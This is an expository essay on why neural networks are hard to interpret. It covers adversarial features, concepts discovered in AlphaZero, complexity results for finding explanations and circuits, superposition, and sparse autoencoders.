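Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, 4 is the fourth power of 3 and 5 is the fifth, so multiplying them gives the ninth power. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and they turn multiplication into addition. The transform that matches them showed a few clear frequencies where the earlier results had been messy, and the network turned out to be adding discrete logarithms.

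The multiplication network is a clear case of representational opacity that was later resolved. Its weights were the same in the earlier analyses and the later one, but researchers had at first lacked the right transformation. If a person had written the network's algorithm, that person could have told them which transformation to use. Researchers found it anyway, partly because mathematicians had known about discrete logarithms for centuries.

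### Patterns that people do not see

A network may also use a pattern that no person knows about. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi gave Scientific American the hypothetical example of a network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer. The network might learn to recognise signs of cancer in tissue that looks healthy to any doctor. Even if its predictions were accurate, a woman could face a terrible choice about surgery, because nobody could tell her what the risk factor was.

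In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues showed that image networks can use patterns of this kind. Researchers already knew that they could make a network classify a dog as a cat by changing the photo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that these tiny changes contained real information about cats, although many researchers had regarded the error as a malfunction.

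To test this, they altered a whole set of training photos in this way and labelled each one as the class that the alteration pointed to. The labels looked wrong to a person, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and a picture of a ship "frog". The researchers trained a new network on these photos alone, then tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. In a stricter version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so anyone who learned from the visible shapes would have got every answer wrong. The network still got about 44% right.

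The network could have learned to classify ordinary photos only from patterns in the alterations that also occur in those photos. Normal training on the same kind of photos gives about 95% accuracy, so these patterns do not account for everything an image network can do. But they are useful, and nothing in training favors patterns that people can see, such as the grass, which anyone could see once Pomerleau had found it. An explanation of such a network in terms of ears and whiskers could therefore leave out part of the real basis for its answer.

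### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The programmer Michael Tyka complained to Scientific American that "the knowledge gets baked into the network, rather than into us". Chess is a good test of whether people can extract some of that knowledge. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It uses a neural network to rate positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations.

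McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated whether the network contained human concepts anyway. For each concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, they fitted a simple formula to predict it from the network's activations. They fitted each formula on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. The formulas predicted many concepts at least partly, often from about step 32,000 of the million training steps onwards. So a network can learn concepts that people share without anyone writing them in. However, the method shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose moves.

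It also finds only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with clearly worse lines. A candidate concept was a direction in the network's activations, a vector v for which

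v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Among the vectors that met this condition, the method chose one with small entries, most of them zero, to leave out irrelevant information.

Many such vectors are useless or stand for familiar ideas, so the researchers tested each concept on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in that concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and kept the concept only if the training improved its results on others. Requirements at this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

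Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
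|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. No comparison group studied other positions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero.

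In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster got none of the four puzzles for this concept right at first and two right afterwards. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the examples of this concept have in common.

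So a person can learn to use some of a network's knowledge without being able to say what it is. Much human expertise is like this too. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told Scientific American that doctors need about 20 years to become good at their work because they cannot learn it all by reading. Knowledge that can't be put into words is enough for a chess player, who only has to find good moves, but scientists are expected to explain their results to colleagues.

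Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins, describes the worries of Mario Krenn, who studies AI as a tool for physicists at the University of Tübingen. Krenn expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", since physicists want to understand everything from first principles. He does not think it is inevitable, and hopes that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, wants to teach people as much of a network's knowledge as possible, but physics has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

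Krenn has reason to expect this soon. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the model GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. Physicists had already solved all of these problems, so the result is little evidence of whether they could follow a solution they could not have found themselves.

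People have also learned from networks without finding out how they work. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* describes how mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometric properties. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the geometric properties and the signature were probably connected. The mathematicians then calculated which geometric properties affected the network's error most. They combined the three that stood out into a new quantity and conjectured how it relates to the signature. A proof of such a conjecture does not depend on the network. The method worked partly because the mathematicians had supplied the geometric properties themselves and knew what each one meant.

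### Learned models that people can read

Many models that come out of training are easy to read, which is a serious problem for the view that networks are opaque because nobody wrote what they know. A linear regression, for example, might estimate a flat's monthly rent in pounds as

200 + 12 × floor area in square metres − 15 × minutes' walk to the station.

The numbers 12 and −15 came from a procedure that minimises the error on a list of past rents, and nobody wrote them. Yet anyone can see that, in this model, an extra square metre adds £12. A small decision tree is just as clear. Its first question might be whether a loan applicant earns less than £20,000 and, depending on the answer, its second might be whether she has repaid an earlier loan. Training determines the questions and their order, but a bank clerk can follow them.

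Learned formulas can express laws of nature. In 2009, Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt presented Eureqa, a program that combined mathematical building blocks by trial and error until they fitted the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Lipson told Scientific American that a model from Eureqa usually has a dozen parameters, while a neural network has millions.

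People who attribute opacity to the lack of an author can reply that a person chose the quantities in the rent formula, the floor area and the walk to the station, and training only found the numbers that go with them. A neural network also constructs its own intermediate quantities, so on this account it is opaque because nobody chose the quantities it calculates with. This version of the view is better, and it fits Pomerleau's grass and the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found. But the networks that learned modular addition also constructed their own quantities, and researchers could still interpret them.

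Suppose a programmer writes the small counting network by hand, and training separately produces exactly the same weights. Only the handwritten network was built to a plan, but anyone could work out in a few minutes how the trained one works. The lack of an author matters much more when working that out would take years. Even when people wrote every line of a huge old program, a company that inherited it from programmers who left long ago may not understand it.

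A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, is more opaque than the small tree but less opaque than the neural network. People choose the inputs, and every question in every tree is as readable as the one about income. But a forest may contain hundreds of trees and thousands of questions, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

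## The view that networks are opaque because they are too large to survey

Every step in a neural network's calculation is a multiplication, an addition or a simple fixed function. Many people think a large network is opaque only because nobody can follow enough of these steps to grasp the whole. This would also explain why a random forest is opaque. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* describes two terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is intelligible if people can, in principle, work out what each relationship in it means, and fathomable to the extent that a person can understand straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs. A forest of hundreds of trees is intelligible but hardly fathomable.

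### Impossible for beings like us

Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In what he called essential epistemic opacity, the person cannot know them all, given the kind of being she is. Zednik points out that Humphreys meant practical impossibility, which depends on a person's time, money and computing power. Someone who lived for a million years and forgot nothing might understand a network that is opaque to us.

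Whether a large network is essentially opaque therefore depends on which elements are relevant. If every weight is relevant, no human could know them all. But if a few dozen internal quantities are enough to explain an answer, size is no longer an obstacle once someone has found them.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a more concrete test, called simulatability. A model passes if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that a linear model with enough inputs would fail, while a compact neural network might pass.

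Whether a model is too large to survey can depend on whether one measures the whole model or a single decision. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than two million nodes. A bank clerk could still follow it for one application in a few minutes, though she would learn almost nothing about how it treats other applicants. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) measures the whole model, counting every node in a tree, every node of every tree in a forest, and every connection in a neural network. A standard neural network has no short path like the tree's 20 questions, because it uses all its connections for every input, even if only some of the neurons matter much for a given token.

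### Eight centuries of reading

Gemma 3 27B is an open-weight language model from Google with about 27 billion parameters. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 54 billion in all. The table is calculated for a person who does one item per second and never sleeps.

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Read the parameters of Gemma 3 27B | 856 years |
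| Do the arithmetic for one token | 1,711 years |
| Do the arithmetic for a 300-token answer | about 513,000 years |
| Read the parameters of a model with a trillion | 31,700 years |

A large language model fails Lipton's test, and so would one a thousand times smaller, since a person would still need more than a year and a half to work through the calculation for a single token. But people rarely understand things by going through every step, so it matters more whether anyone can summarise the calculation.

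### Why the calculation is hard to summarise

A network without activation functions can always be summarized, because its layers are equivalent to a single layer. If such a network used 27 billion weights to connect 1,000 inputs to one output, a computer could replace them with 1,001 numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. A person reading one number per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

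ReLU prevents this because each neuron can be on or off, depending on the input. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network follows one linear rule, but the rule can change whenever a neuron switches. The small counting network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), has three rules for inputs between 0 and 1:

| Total of the two inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
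| 0 | off | off | 0 |
| above 0, up to 1 | on | off | x1 + x2 |
| above 1 | on | on | 2 − x1 − x2 |

Two neurons could have four on-off patterns, but here the second is never on alone, because a total above 1 is also above 0. A network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, each with its own linear rule. For 300 neurons, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

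The actual number can be far lower. If 300 neurons in one layer receive only two inputs, each neuron switches on or off at a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions. But with 300 inputs, all 2³⁰⁰ patterns are possible, since each neuron could respond to a different input. Many language models, including Gemma 3, use smoother activation functions, so their neurons have no sharp boundary between on and off, but these models don't reduce to one linear rule either.

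A long list of rules can also have a very short description. Take a layer of two neurons that computes

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose a layer takes inputs between 0 and 1, doubles any number up to a half, and turns a larger number x into 2 − 2x. Ten such layers in sequence follow 1,024 different linear rules, depending on the input. Someone reading the full list of rules might never notice the pattern, but anyone who looks at the layers can see one simple step repeated ten times. A nonlinear network can't be summarized by a single linear rule, as every linear network can, so people have to find out case by case whether it has another summary.

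### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computers work much faster than people, so they might be able to find short explanations even in very large networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard this is for decision trees, linear models and multilayer networks with ReLU. In their simplified setting, each input is a list of yes-or-no entries and the model either accepts or rejects it. They analysed four questions:

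- Smallest change: would changing at most k entries reverse the decision?
- Shortest reason: are there k or fewer entries that settle the decision, whatever the other entries are?
- Checking a reason: does a given set of entries settle the decision?
- Counting: if some entries stay fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to acceptance?

Suppose a bank's linear model gives 3 points for an income above £20,000, 2 for having repaid an earlier loan and 1 for more than a year at the same address. It accepts anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant who answers no to everything gets 0 points and is rejected. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is an income above £20,000. The shortest reason that guarantees the rejection consists of two of her answers, for example those about income and the earlier loan, because the address could then add only 1 point. A computer can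 find both the change and the reason by ranking the answers by their points, even if there are thousands of them.

No such ranking works for neural networks in general, because the effect of one entry depends on the others. With 100 entries, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten that might be the reason, and about 10²⁷ ways to fill in the other 90 entries for each set. A clever algorithm might avoid most of this work, but Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can do so for every network:

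| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Shortest reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat problems with such algorithms as feasible. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give such an algorithm for all the others. For coNP-complete problems, the evidence for a "no" answer is easy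 to check. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

Networks are hard to analyse because neurons can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2". Combining such neurons can turn a logic puzzle into a network that accepts exactly the puzzle's solutions. Counting the inputs that the network accepts is then the same as counting those solutions, which is a standard #P-complete problem.

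These results only partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. Counting is #P-complete for linear models, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently for them but probably not for networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds that, for a linear model, checking whether some entries settle one applicant's decision is easy, but checking whether the same entries settle the decision for every applicant is coNP-complete. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the question, and some questions are hard even for a model that is easy to read.

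Size matters in only some of these results. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), computers can find several kinds of explanation in polynomial time for a forest with only a few trees, but these explanations remain hard to find for combinations of even a few linear models. For neural networks, the problems in the table are already hard with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues found an effect of depth only with a finer measure of difficulty. By that measure, the smallest change is harder to find in certain networks with 36 layers than in ones with six.

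### Finding the neurons responsible

An engineer may want to know which neurons produced an answer, rather than which entries on the form did. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find a circuit, which they define as a subset of a network's neurons. One of their questions is whether, for a particular input, a circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible circuits of 20 neurons.

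This problem is NP-complete for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. It stays hard when the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. They think the difference in difficulty between one input and all inputs partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that works on their test data but fails elsewhere.

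Some more modest questions are easy to answer. An engineer can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is one that the circuit needs. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons but can still be useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known program for automated circuit discovery, which also removes parts one by one, succeeds because it finds circuits like this rather than the smallest ones. It is also easy to find neurons that are strongly active on every example in one set and weakly active on every example in another.

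All the hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that no efficient algorithm works for every network. Researchers prove them with networks constructed to encode difficult puzzles, and trained networks may be much easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. The networks that learned modular addition are an exception, since researchers worked out their full algorithm. The NP-complete problems may also be more manageable than they sound, because a computer can translate them into logic puzzles for which good solving programs exist. The hardest problems require finding the smallest circuit or the shortest reason, but an engineer may be satisfied with one twice that size.

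### What the hardness results assume

Most of the results above depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, so the assumption means that NP-complete problems take longer than that. The claim that the shortest reason is harder to find for networks than for trees needs a stronger assumption, that Σ₂ᵖ problems are harder than NP problems. To show the effect of depth, Barceló and colleagues had to assume that a certain series of complexity classes gets harder at each level.

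In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) conclude that small circuits remain hard to find, based on another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. A typical W[1] problem is to find k people in a large group who all know each other. The assumption means that, even for small k, no algorithm can solve this problem with work that grows explosively only with k and modestly with the size of the group.

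No one yet knows whether P equals NP. If it does, computers could in principle answer all the yes-or-no questions about explanations and circuits in polynomial time. OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of them made progress on this question.

Later that month an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every condition involves three yes-or-no variables. The hypothesis was that for n variables, any algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm needs about

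2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, which eventually grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for any such c.

None of the results on explanations assumed this hypothesis. But it would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], so there is now one fewer argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. As Fortnow points out, a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true. The refutation has no practical effect on the search for explanations. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer can hold.

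### Large systems that people understand

People understand many systems that are too large to survey. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions, but a physicist can calculate the air's pressure from just its amount, temperature and volume. An operating system can have tens of millions of lines of code, and a programmer can repair its printer software without reading the code that stores files.

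*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* discusses an even clearer example. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their computer took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, and no person could check all the steps. But Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at each point, such as looking for a way to colour case 734, because it followed the method they would have used by hand. If they had trained a neural network to do the same job, they might have been able to tell which case it was working on, but not how it was judging that case.

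These examples show that size alone does not make a system opaque. Size makes a system opaque when people cannot replace its details with something shorter. Averages work for the gas because individual molecules hardly matter. Swapping two molecules leaves the pressure unchanged, whereas swapping two weights in a network usually changes its answers. Developers can still often predict a large network's average loss from the losses of smaller ones, but that does not explain why the bank's network rejected a particular applicant.

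The operating system is a more promising comparison, because its parts do different jobs. In 1962 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described a property, near-decomposability, that makes such systems understandable. In a nearly decomposable system, parts within a group affect each other much more than they affect parts of other groups. Each group behaves almost independently over short periods, and over longer periods the rest of the system affects it only through a few overall quantities. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures soon even out within each room, so one thermometer per room is enough to study how heat moves through the building.

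This can save a lot of work. A system of 1,000 parts that can all affect each other has 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts fall into 20 groups of 50, there are 24,500 pairs within the groups and 190 pairs of groups. An engineer studying one group needs only its 1,225 internal pairs and its links to the other 19 groups.

For size not to matter, a neural network would need groups of this kind, each with a job that people can describe without looking at the rest of the network. The groups would have to exchange only a few quantities, each with a known meaning. In a network with billions of weights, the groups would also have to form larger groups, so that a reader could start with a short overview and go into detail only where necessary. Engineers could test such a description by changing the inside of one group while keeping its outputs the same, then checking that the rest of the network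 behaves as before.

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee such groups, because all its components share one running vector, so any of them can affect all the later ones. Training rewards a low loss and usually doesn't reward keeping jobs separate. But Simon argued that evolution tends to produce nearly decomposable organisms without a designer, because complex things form more easily from stable parts. The modular addition networks also had fairly separate parts, since each frequency produced its own scores and the network added them up. Researchers need experiments to determine whether large language models have enough of this structure, since they can't tell from the number of parameters.

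### Automated readers

A computer can read 27 billion numbers in seconds. Zednik notes that fewer things are practically impossible to know when tools make better use of people's time and computing power. A program, perhaps another language model, could examine and describe every neuron. A network would then be too large to survey only if even the shortest adequate explanation of it were more than a person could take in.

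An automated reader could easily produce too much text for a person to survey. If it wrote one sentence for each of a million neurons, a person who spent ten seconds on each sentence and read for eight hours a day would need almost a year. She would then know something about each neuron but little about how they work together. A useful automated reader would have to combine the descriptions into a much shorter account, which it can do accurately only if the network's structure allows it. The hardness results apply to machines as well as people, as Adolfi and colleagues emphasise in their 2024 paper, so a faster reader is still subject to them.

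The automated reader may be opaque too, so people need a reason to believe its account. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* offers a solution for mathematics. If an opaque network writes a proof and a transparent program checks every step, people can know that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Some explanations of networks are just as easy to check. If the explanation is that a repaid loan would have reversed the bank's decision, the applicant can test this with one more run of the network. But if the explanation is that the network never uses anyone's home address, the bank's engineer would need to confirm this for every possible application, and she may have no quick way to do so.

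## The view that networks are opaque because they store many concepts in the same neurons

Describing a network one neuron at a time only works if each neuron has a meaning that fits into a sentence. Many neurons don't seem to have one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

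Some researchers think networks are opaque mainly because they store many concepts in the same neurons. If each neuron takes part in many concepts, and each concept involves many neurons, then studying neurons one at a time is the wrong way to understand a network. Unlike size, this would also explain why very small models are hard to understand. Bricken and colleagues call their model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", even though the layer they studied has only 512 neurons.

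Storing many concepts in the same neurons also makes the weights harder to interpret. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two connected neurons that each respond to five features (properties of the input that the network represents). The single weight between them governs 25 connections between features, and researchers cannot tell from its value alone which of the 25 matter.

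### Distributed representation and random directions

The idea is older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers contrasted local representation, where each concept has its own unit, with distributed representation, where each concept is a pattern across many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 work as an early argument that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons.

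A network can represent more concepts with the same units if each concept is a pattern of several active units instead of a single unit. A hundred units can represent a hundred concepts at one unit each, but there are about 75 million ways to choose five units out of a hundred. However, patterns can be confused when two concepts occur together. If two five-unit patterns with no units in common are active, the ten active units contain 252 possible patterns of five, and only two of them are correct.

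In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they found the images that activated a given neuron most. For one neuron, these images shared a round stroke at the bottom. They then took a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and found the images for which this sum was largest. Those images also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

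That claim was probably too strong. It relied on judging images by eye, and people easily find a common theme in ten similar pictures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites other work in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

Distributed representation and the 2013 experiment are now mainly of historical interest. They made it plausible that neurons are the wrong units of analysis, but they did not explain why training would mix concepts or how to separate them. Superposition has been the leading explanation since 2022.

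### Three concepts in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. With two units, that space is a plane, and a feature's direction is an arrow in it. When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow to the activations, and the arrow is longer when the feature is stronger. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and a layer of n units has room for n. Superposition means storing more than n features in such a layer, using directions that are not all at right angles.

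Their toy model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's arrow, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts both to bring x′ close to x. The units in h stand in for neurons, but they have no activation function and their values can be negative.

Suppose a model has to store three properties of a text in two units: whether it is in Korean, whether it is a recipe and whether it contains computer code. It can use three arrows of length 1 that are 120° apart:

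- Korean: (1, 0)
- recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a property, the model multiplies the stored pair by that property's arrow, entry by entry, and adds the results. Doing this with the arrows of two different properties gives their overlap, which is −0.5 for every pair here. With the biases at zero, the model produces the following:

| Text | Input (Korean, recipe, code) | Stored pair | Before ReLU | Output |
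|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Korean recipe | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Korean recipe with code | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When a text has only one of the properties, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative numbers. A Korean recipe has two of the properties, and the network recovers each at half strength. When a text has all three, the arrows cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

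Whether this is a good way to store the properties depends on how often they occur together. The alternative is to store Korean and recipe at right angles and ignore code. If each property is present with the same probability, independently of the others, the average squared errors are:

| Probability of each property | Error when ignoring code | Error when storing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
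| 10% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlap therefore does little harm when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues think many features of language are rarely active, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music.

Each unit in this model responds to more than one property. One has a value of 1 for Korean text and −0.5 for both recipes and code, and the other is positive for recipes and negative for code. Rotating the arrows wouldn't change this, because a unit responds to just one property only if the arrows for the other two are both at right angles to the unit's axis. Two arrows 120° apart in a plane can't both be at right angles to the same axis.

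Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. They trained a model with two units on five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a positive overlap of 0.31. ReLU doesn't remove positive values, so models with such overlaps learn negative biases that push the unwanted values below zero.

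Without ReLU, superposition never helps. The model would reconstruct a Korean text as (1, −0.5, −0.5), and errors like this would do more harm than ignoring code altogether. Even when features are rare, some may not be stored. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and describes a phase in which the stored features overlap while others are left out.

Real layers have thousands of units, which gives superposition much more room than a plane does. A layer can have only as many directions exactly at right angles to each other as it has units, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of units. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between most pairs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks in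 which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the task is to recover the larger network, which would be readable.

They also found that toy models can do simple calculations, such as absolute values, on overlapping features. But they used artificial data with rare features built in, and they admit "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Training a second network to separate the concepts

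Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks that don't mix concepts by forcing them to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four equally likely kinds of text each require a different next token. If the neuron is on for just one kind, the model predicts that kind correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

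Most of the work since then has tried to separate the concepts after training, with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. A decoder then uses the list to rebuild the original activations. Each number in the list says how much of one fixed direction to add, and together these directions form a dictionary. In the classic version, training minimises

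‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x stands for the original activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and the f's for the numbers in the list, which cannot be negative. The researchers choose λ, which sets how strongly to favour short lists.

The triangle of Korean, recipe and code shows why accurate reconstruction isn't enough. An autoencoder with the right three directions can rebuild the stored pair (1, 0) exactly as 1 × Korean. It can also rebuild it exactly as 1.5 × Korean + 0.5 × recipe + 0.5 × code, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty favors the first version because its coefficients add up to 1, while those of the second add up to 2.5.

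The penalty also makes f slightly too small. To rebuild an arrow of length 1 with λ at 0.2, the best value of f is 0.9 rather than 1, because lowering f to 0.9 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the others to zero.

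### What the dictionaries contain

Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of up to 131,072 features from the layer of 512 neurons, and they most closely examined the dictionary with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

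Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron most similar to it in activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, said after this work that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the running vector halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a given token. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern came from the largest autoencoder. It responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures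 of the bridge, though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

The dictionaries also contained features for flattery, deception and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these features, because a model with a feature for lies doesn't necessarily lie.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by putting its rebuilt activations back into the model and running the rest of the model on them. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

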